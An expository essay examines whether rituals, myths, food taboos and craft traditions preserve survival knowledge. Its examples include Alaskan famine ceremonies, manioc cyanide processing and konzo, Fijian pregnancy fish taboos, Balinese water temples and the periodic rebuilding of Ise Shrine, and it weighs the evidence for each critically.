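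These results only partly fit the theory. Minc had expected myths and folktales to deal with short-term shortages and rituals to deal with long ones, but the myths stressed long ones too. She explains this by the myths' greater authority, since people regarded them as true history and folktales as fiction. The count for myths also depends heavily on one story, Aiyagomahala, which supplies seven of the 18 references, while her statistical test treats each reference as independent evidence.

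### What the ceremonies contained

Before the spring whale hunt, crews cleaned every trace of land animals from their weapons and put on new clothes. They avoided eating caribou and burned the bones of land animals at the edge of the ice. The men spent four days in their communal house thinking about whales, while the captain emptied his ice cellar and gave away the old meat. When the crew landed a whale, the captain's wife poured fresh water over its nose and blowhole to welcome it. They returned its head to the sea so that its spirit could come back.

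The Nunamiut followed similar rules in reverse, keeping anything from the sea away from the caribou hunt. On the coast, a hunter who killed a caribou rubbed blubber on its hooves.

According to local belief, land animals had spirit doubles in the sea, and sea animals had doubles on land. The killer whale was the wolf's double, and wolves that starved on land could go to sea and become killer whales. Minc reads the ceremonies as a model of how the two food supplies worked. The taboos kept land and sea apart, but the gifts of fresh water and blubber acknowledged that each animal also belonged to the other side. In this reading, the lesson for hungry people was to do as the wolves did and switch to the other food supply.

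The ceremonies contain no mention of hunger, and people explained them as a way of showing the animals respect. The two staple foods, bowhead and caribou, weren't paired with each other either. The bowhead's double was the muskox, and the caribou's was a small humpback whale. Performing the rituals exactly also protected actions, such as pouring the water, more than the belief in doubles, which supplies the supposed lesson. And coastal and inland families met every summer to trade, so they hardly needed a ceremony to learn that the other zone had food.

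The 1989 study *The spirit of survival* examines how people in North Alaska changed their ways of coping over 1,000 years as their society and the animals changed. When conditions change like this, a ritual that stays the same may preserve advice that no longer works.

### Why people keep a ritual the same

Minc drew on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who studied the Maring of highland Papua New Guinea. In *Ritual, Time, and Eternity* (1992), Rappaport defines ritual as the performance of "more or less invariant sequences of formal acts and utterances" that the performers did not devise themselves. This invariance can be very strict. Numerous baptisms in the Catholic diocese of Phoenix did not count because a priest had changed one word. *How Might Ritual Serve as a Medium of Exchange* describes this case but points out that no two performances can be identical, because the time and usually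 the people differ. In Alaska, a crew's spiritual adviser could add taboos for one season without changing the main ceremony.

Rappaport also explains how ritual can support a rule even among people who privately doubt it. Anyone who takes part in a ritual publicly accepts the order it represents, whatever they believe. If they later break its rules, they break an obligation that everyone saw them accept. Rappaport (1994), in *On the Evolution of Morality and Religion*, connects this to the problem of lying. Language makes it easy to say false things, and a community can't function if its members have to question every message.

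A promise to share food during a famine is easy to make in good times. A hunter who gives away meat in front of his neighbours every spring is more convincing, because he gives up the same meat whether or not he means the promise. If everyone knows when the ceremony takes place, they will notice who stays away.

The Maring ritual cycle shows how such obligations can organise life for years without a chief to enforce them. People end a war by planting a shrub called *rumbim*. They then garden and raise pigs for 6 to 20 years, until they have enough pigs for the sacrifices they owe. After they uproot the shrub, they hold a festival for a little over a year, where they sacrifice pigs to their ancestors and repay their allies. They may fight again only after a closing ritual. Rappaport argues that the cycle regulates fighting, farming and pig-keeping.

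### Frequent calm rituals and rare intense ones

If a full cycle takes 8 to 20 years, a Maring adult sees two to six cycles in 50 years. This is a problem for the idea that rare rituals stay accurate, because someone has to remember the last performance well enough to spot a mistake in the next.

The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, who also worked in Papua New Guinea, distinguishes two patterns of ritual by the kind of memory they produce. In one, the doctrinal mode, people frequently perform calm rituals, such as weekly church services. Repetition builds semantic memory, which is general knowledge that people can use without recalling when they learned it. Regular churchgoers know what happens in a service but can hardly tell one Sunday's service from another's. They also notice when a preacher departs from the usual teaching.

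In the imagistic mode, people go through rare and intense rituals, such as a painful initiation. These leave episodic memories of the particular event and the people who were there. Participants often feel bound to each other for life. But nobody drills them in what the ritual means, so they work it out for themselves and may reach different conclusions.

By this account, frequent rituals should be better at preserving an instruction, and rare ones at creating the loyalty that makes people share. Rappaport similarly suggests that frequent rituals can make rules feel like second nature, while long or painful ones may change participants more deeply.

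The Alaskan hunting ceremonies were solemn and were held every spring, so they were closer to the doctrinal mode. They could in principle have preserved advice that people needed only once a century, because accuracy depends on the time between performances, not the time between famines.

### Famine in other foragers' stories

Stories that openly mention hunger need less interpretation than rituals. In *A Frugal (Re)Past*, Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama (2009) looked for information about food shortages in the folklore of peoples who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. They found 206 such peoples in a standard anthropological atlas and sorted them into 83 clusters. They planned to choose one people at random from each cluster and use its largest story collection. If a people had no published collection, they drew another from the same cluster.

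In the paper's trial of the first 24 collections, most from the Americas, 23 contained relevant information. Some stories describe famines and their causes, while others condemn greed and laziness or praise generosity and hard work. The exception was the collection from the Aranda of Australia, whose stories describe in great detail where to find food and water but never mention hunger.

The count of 23 out of 24 collections does not show that the risk of hunger shaped the stories, because there was no comparison group. A collection counted even if its only relevant story was about a stingy man, and farmers and city-dwellers tell such stories too.

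Foraging groups differ in how often they tell stories about starvation. Among the Beaver people of northwestern Canada, who struggled to find enough food, 19 of 85 stories mention starvation or food shortage. The anthropologist Franz Boas noticed that Kwakiutl starvation stories came mainly from groups at the heads of inlets, not from those near the open sea, where fish and seals were plentiful. This suggests that people tell famine stories where they need them, but it may equally mean that people talk about what happens to them, whether or not the stories help.

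*Winter hunger, winter myths* (Sobel and Bettles, 2000) identifies 28 myths of the Klamath and Modoc of Oregon and California in which hunger is an explicit theme. The myths present mutual exchange as the ideal response, but also recommend skilled hunting and fishing, storing and conserving food, moving, and eating a wider range of foods. Some of these strategies do not appear in other accounts of the two peoples, so the myths may preserve practices that outsiders never recorded. Crater Lake Institute's *The Klamath Indians of Southern Oregon Cascades* notes that people usually told myths in winter, when hunger was a relevant subject but people also had little else to do.

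Besides general advice to share, people in a famine need to know which plants they can eat. *When Everything Was Scarce* (Turner and Davis 1993) lists more than 100 plants that people in northwestern North America used when food ran short. The archaeologist Steven Mithen has suggested that some rituals preserve practical details, such as how to prepare poisonous plants that people eat only in a famine. Such details would be easier to check than Minc's spirit doubles, because researchers could test whether a procedure removes the poison.

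### How to test the theory

Someone who already knows what a society needed can interpret almost any ritual as providing it. The ceremony in which the whaling captain emptied his ice cellar fits two opposite readings equally well: he may have been feeding his neighbours at the leanest time of year, or giving away the community's reserve just before a hunt that often failed.

Minc acknowledges part of this problem. She did not search systematically for themes that would make survival harder, though she noticed few of them, and she says that her theory needs comparisons with other cultures. It makes several predictions that researchers could check:

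- **Rituals should change less than stories in the same community.** The Bagre gives mixed evidence, because its ceremonies kept their order much better than its recitation kept its wording.
- **Rituals should contain more famine knowledge where famines are rare and severe.** Researchers would need to compare many societies' rituals with independent climate records. Scalise Sugiyama and Sugiyama sampled only stories and did not compare them with such records, and nobody appears to have done this for rituals.
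- **People who don't know the local ecology should be able to work out the right response from the ritual.** They should also do better than with rituals from places where that response would be useless. Minc instead chose her themes after working out which strategies would help, and there seems to be no blind test of this kind.
- **In a real famine, people should do what the ritual implies.** The Alaskan caribou collapse of the late 1800s might have been a good test, but new diseases, firearms and paid work were changing people's lives at the same time.

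It is easier to test a ritual whose effects show up every year, such as the Balinese water-temple ceremonies that help farmers coordinate irrigation.

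## Rules followed without knowing the reason

A chemist can measure whether a traditional recipe removes a poison, whereas it is hard to test whether a hunting ceremony taught anyone to survive a famine. The best-known such recipe is for bitter manioc, or cassava, a tropical crop whose roots contain cyanogens, compounds that release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the example famous in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), where he argued that people often do better to trust an inherited practice than to reason about it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints much of the relevant chapter.

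### How Amazonian cooks remove the poison

The main cyanide-releasing compound in manioc is linamarin, which an intact root stores apart from the enzyme that breaks it down. When a grater or an animal's teeth crush the cells, the enzyme mixes with the linamarin and turns it into acetone cyanohydrin, which then breaks down into acetone and hydrogen cyanide (McKey, Cavagnaro and colleagues, 2010, *Chemical ecology in coupled human and natural systems*). Hydrogen cyanide dissolves in water and evaporates easily, so a cook can wash it out or drive it off with heat.

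The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon do this over several days:

| Step | Effect on the cyanogens |
|---|---|
| Scrape and grate the roots | Breaks the cells, so the enzyme reaches the linamarin |
| Wash the pulp to separate liquid, starch and fibre | Carries dissolved cyanogens into the liquid |
| Boil the liquid to make a drink | Drives off hydrogen cyanide |
| Leave the starch and fibre for two days | Gives the remaining cyanogens time to break down |
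| Bake the starch and fibre as bread | Drives off more hydrogen cyanide |

Amazonian methods typically remove 97 to 99% of the cyanogens. When people in the Brazilian Amazon make dry flour, for example, the cyanide content can fall from 160 milligrams per kilogram in the root to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting.

Boiling the whole root is the obvious shortcut, but heat destroys the enzyme before it can break down the linamarin. Bacteria in the gut can then release the cyanide after the meal. According to Henrich, boiling still reduces the bitter taste and prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning. A cook who judged by taste would therefore think boiling was enough. It would also save her a lot of work, since Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on manioc. If her family developed goitre or nerve damage years later, she would have little reason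 to blame the recipe. Because the full method works, she would also have seen few cases of poisoning to learn from.

Henrich concludes that people keep the long method because they have faith in what earlier generations did. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suggest a simpler reason for the last steps. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relied on, whether the two-day wait changed the bread. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough taste and a texture that people prefer, and that the last steps take time but little effort. The hard work comes earlier, when the cook can taste the difference it makes. Mercier and Morin accept that Tukanoans may like sour bread because they grew up with it, and propose a taste test with people from other cultures.

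If they are right, the women have a good reason to wait, but it has nothing to do with cyanide. That reason may preserve the wait better than faith would, because anyone who skips it gets worse bread within days.

The claim that Amazonians escape chronic poisoning also needs some care, because McKey and colleagues found no South American studies that measured cyanide's by-products in people's blood or urine. They also point out that the body needs sulphur to detoxify cyanide, and that many Amazonians get plenty from fish. Many African methods remove about as much cyanogen as Amazonian ones, so diet may explain the difference in disease as much as processing does.

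### Shortcuts in Africa

Manioc reached Africa about 400 years ago, probably without all of the Amazonians' knowledge about it. African farmers developed their own methods, which were often very good. In a Nigerian survey that McKey and colleagues cite, over 90% of farmers and 70% of food processors did not think of manioc as toxic. The process for making *gari*, the usual product there, removes the poison so well that people can use it for a lifetime without learning what it is for.

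Elsewhere, outbreaks of konzo continue. The disease comes on in less than a week and permanently damages the nerves that control the legs, mostly in children and young women. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* reports that konzo is usually found in 1 to 5% of people in affected areas, and sometimes in 20%.

In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling compared two regions of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. In Bandundu, where konzo was common, women used to soak cassava roots for four or five nights. After a new highway to the capital opened in 1975, traders asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because longer soaking made them softer and they broke on the lorries. Some women then cut the soaking to a single night to earn cash sooner. In Bas-Zaire,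 which had sold cassava to the capital for decades, all 20 women the researchers interviewed soaked roots for at least four nights, and the villages had no konzo.

When asked how they knew that roots were ready, nearly all the women in Bas-Zaire mentioned a minimum number of days. None of the 50 women in Bandundu did, and they looked for floating roots, bubbles and softness. A fixed number may be easier to defend against a trader than a judgement about bubbles, though women in Bandundu could also have stopped using a minimum because of the shortcuts. The daily dish in Bas-Zaire, *chikwangue*, also helped because it requires soft, well-soaked roots.

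The researchers then asked two women to make flour by three shortcuts. The level considered safe is 10 milligrams of cyanide equivalent per kilogram.

| Shortcut | Cyanogens in the flour (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Whole roots soaked one night, dried four days | 115 |
| Roots soaked one night, pounded into small pieces, dried one day | 26 |
| Roots soaked two nights, pounded into small pieces, dried one day | 185 |

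An extra night of soaking made the flour about seven times more toxic, although the researchers had expected it to help. They think the softer roots dried so fast after pounding that the linamarin stopped breaking down, while the roots soaked for one night stayed damp and the enzyme kept working. This strongly supports Henrich's claim that nobody can safely work out the steps by common sense.

But the women in Bandundu, unlike the cook in his story who reasons her way into a mistake, knew that short-soaked roots caused dizziness and vomiting within hours, and health workers had told them about the link with konzo. They took the risk because they were poor, and 58% said they shortened the soaking to sell more manioc. Mlingi, Assey and colleagues (1993), in *Determinants of cyanide exposure from cassava in a konzo-affected population*, likewise found that people in a Tanzanian village with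 konzo shortened the processing because of food shortage and trade. McKey and colleagues conclude that farmers mostly lack choices, not knowledge.

Diet also matters. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes three outbreaks in which people of the same ethnic group living only five kilometres away had almost no konzo. They ate more fish or game.

Cooks in ancient Mexico soaked maize in an alkaline solution, which releases the vitamin niacin. Europeans adopted the crop without the soaking. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), an essay on Henrich's book, puts the later toll in the United States at three million cases of vitamin deficiency and up to 100,000 deaths. Soaking also loosens the skins and makes a dough that holds together, so Mexican cooks had a visible reason to do it.

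### Fish that pregnant women avoid in Fiji

*The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) is a study of food taboos in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. Some fish there can cause ciguatera, a poisoning from toxins made by microscopic reef organisms. The toxins build up along the food chain and are most dangerous in large predatory fish. They can cause diarrhoea and tingling for weeks, harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58% said they had had fish poisoning.

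The researchers asked 70 women which of 17 foods were taboo in pregnancy. More than 87% named each of the five foods that the researchers had chosen as toxic: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Fewer than 5% named staples such as yams. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich says that when he asked why, many women said they did not know or that it was the custom. Some said shark would give the baby rough skin and moray eel would give it smelly joints.

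From the histories of 269 pregnancies, the researchers worked out how often women had been poisoned at different times:

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Pregnant | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

On average, the women had spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference, they prevented about one poisoning for every four women over their lifetimes (2.7 × 0.027 + 4.7 × 0.043 ≈ 0.27 per woman), so hardly any woman could learn from her own experience that the taboos worked.

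The taboos may not have caused the whole difference. Nearly all the women kept them, so the researchers had to compare the same women at different times, relying on the women's memories. Some women also find all fish disgusting in early pregnancy, so the table gives the last 28 weeks separately. The theory doesn't easily explain why the lowest rate came during breastfeeding, when most women no longer avoided turtle and only a slim majority avoided shark. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women's resistance to the toxins recovers after pregnancy. They present the figures as a step towards showing that the taboos protect women, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

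Most women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Nearly a third also mentioned elders, and nearly a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience. Villagers largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one received 60 nominations. A girl who heard a list with mistakes at home could therefore check it with a woman the village trusted.

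About 13 to 37% of women also avoided some foods that were safe or much less dangerous, including octopus and freshwater eel. Freshwater eels aren't toxic, but the villagers think of them as similar to morays. Women who avoided them agreed less with the consensus about other foods, which suggests they had learned the rules less well and filled a gap by analogy.

An ethnographer recorded similar taboos at the other end of Fiji in the early 1930s. They are therefore at least three generations old, but nobody knows how much older.

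### Water temples in Bali

Balinese rice farmers have to share water and control pests, and no household can do both alone. Rice terraces need flooding at certain stages, and there isn't enough river water for everyone to flood at once. But if neighbours plant at different times, rats and insects can move from one ripening field to the next all year. If everyone in a large area harvests together and then leaves the fields fallow, the pests starve.

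The anthropologist Stephen Lansing described how temples coordinate planting and irrigation, most fully in *Priests and Programmers* (1991). Farmers who share a canal belong to an association called a *subak*. Several subaks share a water temple, where their representatives agree on planting dates. Ceremonies mark each stage of the crop, from the first release of water to the harvest, so anyone who follows the ritual calendar also follows the irrigation schedule. At the top of the system, a temple beside a crater lake honours the goddess who is said to provide the water, and its priests help settle disputes.

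Lansing and John Miller later reduced the problem to a game between an upstream and a downstream farmer. A full harvest is worth 1. If both plant at the same time, the downstream farmer loses a share *d* to lack of water. If they plant at different times, each loses a share *p* to pests.

| | Upstream harvest | Downstream harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Same planting date | 1 | 1 − *d* |
| Different dates | 1 − *p* | 1 − *p* |

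The upstream farmer always prefers that both plant on the same date. The downstream farmer agrees only if pests would destroy more of the crop (*p*) than water shortage would (*d*). If *d* is 0.2 and *p* is 0.4, planting together gives the upstream farmer a harvest of 1 and the downstream farmer 0.8, while planting apart gives each of them 0.6. If *p* is only 0.1, the downstream farmer would rather plant apart. Pests therefore give upstream farmers a selfish reason to share water, because a neighbour with enough water will keep to the common date.

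In 1993 Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer published a simulation of 172 subaks along two rivers that included rainfall, river flow, rice growth and pests. Pests kept yields low when each subak chose its own planting dates, and water shortages kept them low when all the subaks planted together. Yields were highest when subaks coordinated in groups about the size of the real temple groups. In another version, each subak started with a random schedule and copied any neighbour that had a better harvest. Coordinated groups much like the temple network soon formed, so farmers could have arrived at the system without anyone planning it.

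The Green Revolution was a rough test of the temple schedules. In the 1970s the Indonesian government promoted fast-growing rice and urged farmers to plant as often as they could, regardless of those schedules. Water schedules fell into disorder, and brown planthoppers and a viral disease destroyed crops. Many farmers returned to the temple schedules in the 1980s. The Asian Development Bank, which had paid for new irrigation works, later accepted that replacing the traditional system had been a costly mistake.

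However, when the schedule changed, farmers were also growing new rice varieties and spraying insecticides that killed the planthoppers' natural enemies. Indonesia had planthopper outbreaks far from Bali's temples, and the government banned many of those insecticides for rice in 1986. Other anthropologists object that Lansing's account leaves out politics. Stefan Helmreich argued that the simulation omitted the state and colonial history, and Brigitta Hauser-Schäublin argued that kings had more to do with irrigation than Lansing allowed.

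Bali is also only a partial example of people following rules without knowing the reason. Farmers there know that a shared fallow reduces pests, but they can't easily see the best size for a group of subaks. The calendar lets them coordinate without working that size out.

### Children who copy useless steps

Psychologists have tested how readily people copy steps that do nothing. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed 12 young chimpanzees and a group of three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward from a box. The demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole in the top, then opened a door in the front and used the stick to pull out the reward. The first step was useless, because a barrier inside kept the stick away from the reward. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees tended to copy both steps. When it was transparent and they could see the barrier, they mostly skipped the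 first step. The children usually copied both steps with either box.

Henrich summarises later experiments on this behaviour, which psychologists call overimitation. People copy useless actions when they are alone, when they think the experiment has finished, and even after the experimenter tells them not to. They copy more as they get older, and more from an older or more respected person.

This tendency would help a child learn to process manioc, but the experiments do not show that it keeps anyone doing the work. Pushing a stick into a box takes a few seconds, while a Tukanoan woman spends hours a day on manioc. Children may also copy actions they don't think are useful, either to please the adult or because they think the actions are rules of a game. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found in 2015 that Aka children in the Central African Republic overimitated very little compared with Western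 children, although Aka adults did so more.

### A wheel that improved without a theory

Copying can only preserve a method, so someone must have improved it first. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people need to understand a method to improve it. French students, in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next student in the chain.

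The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to about 146 in the fifth. But students at the end of the chains were no better than those at the start at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. A wheel is easier to turn when its weights are close to the centre, and an off-centre balance can give it a faster start. Most students did not understand both effects.

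In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no more than in the first set of chains. Students who inherited a theory about one of the two effects tended to explore only designs that fitted it, and they understood the other effect less well. An incomplete explanation can therefore narrow what people try and what they learn.

The experiment is hard to apply to knowledge whose effects take a long time to appear, mainly because the wheel gives a result within a minute. Students could reject a bad design without understanding it because they could measure its speed. A cook who shortens the soaking has no similar way to measure slow poisoning. The experiment shows how people can improve a bow or a boat without understanding why the changes work, but it is much less useful for explaining a recipe whose benefits nobody sees.

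The wheel also had only a few movable parts, so trial and error could achieve a lot. François Osiurak and colleagues reported in 2021 that people's skill at reasoning about physical objects did affect how well technology improved as it passed along chains of people. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood questioned Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania and found that the men understood some of the mechanics of their bows but not all. Such partial understanding is probably more common than either full understanding or none.

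### Why Leviticus forbids pork

Religious food laws often give no practical reason. Leviticus 11 allows people to eat land animals that both have split hooves and chew the cud. It forbids the pig because it has split hooves but doesn't chew the cud.

The anthropologist Marvin Harris, in *Cows, Pigs, Wars and Witches* (1974), gave an ecological explanation for the religious ban on pork. Cattle, sheep and goats live on grass and provide milk, wool or labour as well as meat. Pigs can't live on grass, so they compete with people for grain, and they need shade and water to keep cool. As people cleared the forests of the Middle East, pigs became a luxury. Harris thought a complete ban worked better than leaving each household to decide, because pork was still tempting.

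Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that Leviticus bans pork because the pig doesn't fit its categories. She thought every society sorts the world into categories and treats whatever falls between them as dirty. For a herding people, proper food animals had split hooves and chewed the cud, and the pig has split hooves but doesn't chew the cud. Her explanation also covers the camel and the hare, which Leviticus describes as chewing the cud without having split hooves.

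Neither explanation is easy to test. Harris has to explain why a society would need to ban an animal that wasn't worth keeping, and pigs can live on household waste. Douglas can explain almost any list of forbidden animals by choosing categories afterwards to fit it, and she later rejected much of her own account. The archaeology does not settle the question. Pig bones are rare in the highland villages of early Israel and more common at several Philistine sites near the coast. A dry landscape, a religious rule or a wish to differ from the neighbours could explain this pattern. In 2013 Lidar Sapir-Hen and colleagues found that pigs became more common in parts of the northern kingdom of Israel in the eighth century BC but stayed rare in Judah, so even Israelites did not all avoid pigs to the same degree.

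The Fijian study suggests that meat may also become taboo easily. All the women who avoided the meat of land animals in pregnancy avoided pork, and only one mentioned beef as well. Henrich and Henrich think that people may readily learn to avoid meat because it often carries parasites, and that pigs stand out because they eat waste or seem more like humans. The taboo on Yasawa comes from neither the deforested hills that Harris describes nor the list in Leviticus.

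Whatever its origin, the rule against eating pork has lasted well over 2,000 years, even in climates where pigs are cheap to keep. Avoiding pork became a sign of belonging to a community, which gives people a reason to continue even if the rule no longer saves grain.

### A year of rest for the land

Leviticus 25 forbids the Israelites to sow their fields or prune their vines in every seventh year, which it calls a sabbath of the land. They may eat what grows by itself, and Exodus 23 adds that the poor and the wild animals may eat what is left.

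A fallow year can store moisture and let the soil recover, but farmers in dry country commonly rest their fields much more often than one year in seven, for example every second year. An extra fallow year every seventh year would add little to that, and it would probably be too little if they grew crops in the other six years without a break. This weakens the view of some readers that the seventh-year rest was an early form of soil conservation.

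The timing is the stronger objection. A farmer who rests a different seventh of the land each year loses about 14% of the harvest annually. If the whole country rests in the same year, it loses an entire harvest at once and must then sow and wait for the next crop. Leviticus addresses this with God's promise that the sixth year will produce enough for three. The First Book of Maccabees describes a town that had too little food to withstand a siege because it was a sabbatical year.

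A common date has social advantages. Everyone can see who is breaking the rule, as with a hunting feast, and the poor know when fields will be open. The rule could also have encouraged people to store grain, which would help in an unexpected famine. This is speculation, but it fits the reasons given in the text better than soil chemistry does.

### Can selection explain useful rules?

Henrich uses cultural evolution to explain how rules can work without anyone understanding them. People copy those who seem healthy and successful, so useful practices spread even if nobody knows which practice caused the success. *Electronic Supplementary Information (ESM) for The Evolution of Cultural Adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010), the supplement to the Fijian study, gives an example with 20 foods, half good and half bad. If each good choice makes a person slightly more likely to be copied, and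 each bad one slightly less, the population gradually moves towards eating the ten good foods. The more a food matters, the more reliably people make the right choice about it.

This is a problem for knowledge that is useful only over long periods. A rule that prevents one poisoning for every four women has only a small effect on who looks successful, and a tsunami warning has none until a tsunami comes.

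Selection could also work on whole groups, if those without a useful rule die out or scatter. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast this would happen. About 2 to 31% of local groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. They concluded that a useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

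Suppose that a share *e* of the groups without the rule dies out each generation, that no groups with the rule die out, and that the surviving groups fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the rule to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *e*) per generation. This ratio must grow 81-fold for the rule to spread from 10% to 90% of groups.

| Groups without the rule that die out per generation | Time to spread from 10% to 90% |
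|---|---|
| 2% | about 218 generations (5,400 years) |
| 10% | about 42 generations (1,000 years) |
| 31% | about 12 generations (300 years) |

Amazonians have grown manioc for 8,000 years or more, so selection between groups had time to act there. Africans have grown it for only about 16 generations, yet many of them developed effective methods. They must have done much of this faster, by experimenting and copying each other.

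People can copy a successful neighbour within a season. Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy* (2019) quotes Henrich's example of a New Guinea village that adopted new rules for raising pigs. Women were to feed the pigs more and gossip less, and men were to grow more sweet potatoes. The villagers also sang to the pigs. Pig production rose in the short term, but nobody tried to find out whether the singing helped.

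The village had taken its rules from the Fore, who were known for raising pigs well. The Fore also had a custom of eating their dead relatives, which spread a fatal brain disease called kuru. The Fore said they had adopted the custom from neighbours only a few generations earlier. Kuru can take decades to appear, and the Fore blamed it on sorcery. At its height, in the late 1950s, the disease killed around 200 people a year. The custom spread by copying even though it was harmful, and the harm was hard to notice for the same reason as the benefit of soaking manioc, because it appeared only after a long delay.

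Robert Edgerton collected many other harmful customs in *Sick Societies* (1992). He objected to anthropologists' habit of assuming that any long-lasting custom must be good for the people who keep it. A society can survive for centuries with bad practices if they aren't bad enough to destroy it, or if its neighbours are no better off. A reader quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Cultural Evolution* similarly asks whether people invent many wasteful rituals and only occasionally hit on one that removes poison.

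Food taboos outside Fiji give mixed results. The Sikuani of Colombia avoid large predatory fish in pregnancy for fear of water spirits, and *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* notes that such fish accumulate pesticides and heavy metals. These are largely modern pollutants, so the taboo may help now for a reason that did not exist when it began. Other taboos seem to do harm. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* reports that mothers in the Komodo district of Indonesia keep fish from infants because they think it causes allergies or upset stomachs. In the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. In parts of Papua New Guinea, *Food taboos* reports, menstruating women may not eat fresh meat, partly because people fear this would spoil the hunting.

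Women in Komodo learn their taboo from their mothers, just as women in Yasawa do, so the way people pass on a rule reveals little about whether it works. To find out, researchers would need to list all the food taboos in many societies, not just those with a good explanation, and compare them with local hazards. *Food taboos during pregnancy*, a 2022 cross-cultural analysis, is a start. It finds few such taboos among foragers and none among the Hadza. Among farmers, many of the taboos are meant to prevent large babies and difficult births.

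### When conditions change

People who follow a rule without knowing the reason for it can't tell when it has stopped working. Manioc, for example, produces more cyanide-releasing compounds in a drought. McKey and colleagues report that flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 parts per million of cyanide in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. Hungry people also cut the drying short, but even a cook who followed the usual method exactly would have started with roots that were more poisonous.

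Sometimes knowing the reason could weaken a practice. The Naskapi of Labrador used to heat a caribou's shoulder blade and read the cracks as a map to decide where to hunt. Henrich suggests that the cracks were more or less random, which stopped hunters from returning to the same places and teaching the caribou to avoid them. If the hunters had decided that the bone could not be used to predict the future, they might have gone back to their own hunches. However, Henrich's account includes no comparison of hunts with and without the bone.

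For manioc, knowing the reason is clearly useful. Once chemists understood how linamarin breaks down, they could design a new step for flour that was still too toxic. The cook wets the flour, spreads it in a thin layer and leaves it for a few hours while the cyanide escapes. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* (Nhassico, Bradbury and colleagues, 2015) describes teaching this to women in three Mozambican villages, which had 72 cases of konzo in total, to prepare them for the next drought.

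## Crafts that survive by being practised, and how they are lost

Shaping a cypress beam by hand is harder to explain than the wetting method for cassava flour, which a health worker can describe in a few sentences. Much of the carpenter's skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea well known, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced carpenter can feel when a plane is about to tear the grain, but a beginner who has read about that feeling will still spoil some wood before recognising it.

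Such a craft lasts only if someone who has done the work is there when a beginner tries it. Suppose people work for 45 years, from age 20 to 65, and a community needs a certain job done at fixed intervals. A worker has to take part in at least two of these jobs to learn on one and teach on the next.

| Years between jobs | Jobs in a 45-year working life | Share of workers who do the job at least twice |
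|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 45 | 100% |
| 20 | 2 or 3 | 100% |
| 40 | 1 or 2 | about 13% |
| 60 | 0 or 1 | 0% |

If nobody does a job for longer than a working life, no one is left to teach it from experience. The skill then dies out unless people also use it for other work or can reconstruct it from records and old examples.

### Rebuilding Ise Shrine

Ise Jingu, in central Japan, is the country's most revered Shinto shrine. About every 20 years, carpenters build a new sanctuary on a plot beside the old one. Priests move the deity's sacred objects into it, and workers take the old building apart. Tradition dates the first rebuilding to 690, and the 62nd took place in 2013, so the average gap has been nearly 22 years.

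The 20-year interval suits the training of carpenters. Someone who joins at 20 can learn on one rebuilding, do skilled work on the next at 40 and lead another at 60. Each rebuilding takes about nine years, the South China Morning Post reports, which leaves only about 11 years between the end of one project and the start of the next. Roughly 70% of carpenters could therefore work on at least part of three rebuildings, compared with a quarter if each took only a moment.

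Carpenters can also use their skills between rebuildings at Ise. Kawai Takami, whom Kyoto Journal interviewed, worked on the 62nd rebuilding but spends most of his time on other traditional buildings and on teaching. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Ise Grand Shrine*, workers also rebuild 43 other structures at the complex every 40 years. Going by the table above, few carpenters would work on the same structure twice, but the methods are presumably similar.

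*Soul of Japan*, a booklet quoted in Filmscalpel's *Shikinen Sengu*, presents passing on technical skills as an important purpose of the rebuilding. This may be a modern interpretation, since the early legislation described in the Encyclopedia of Shinto required new materials and public funds, set the ceremony's timing and assigned responsibility for each task. Nobody knows for certain why the interval was 20 years. Thatched roofs and wooden posts set in the ground rot quickly, and Shinto places great value on purity and renewal, so there were reasons to rebuild other than training. About thirty Shinto rituals mark stages of the construction, according to *Japan's Ise Shrine and Its Thirteen-Hundred-Year-Old Reconstruction Tradition* (1998). They give people a religious reason to keep to the schedule, whatever its original purpose.

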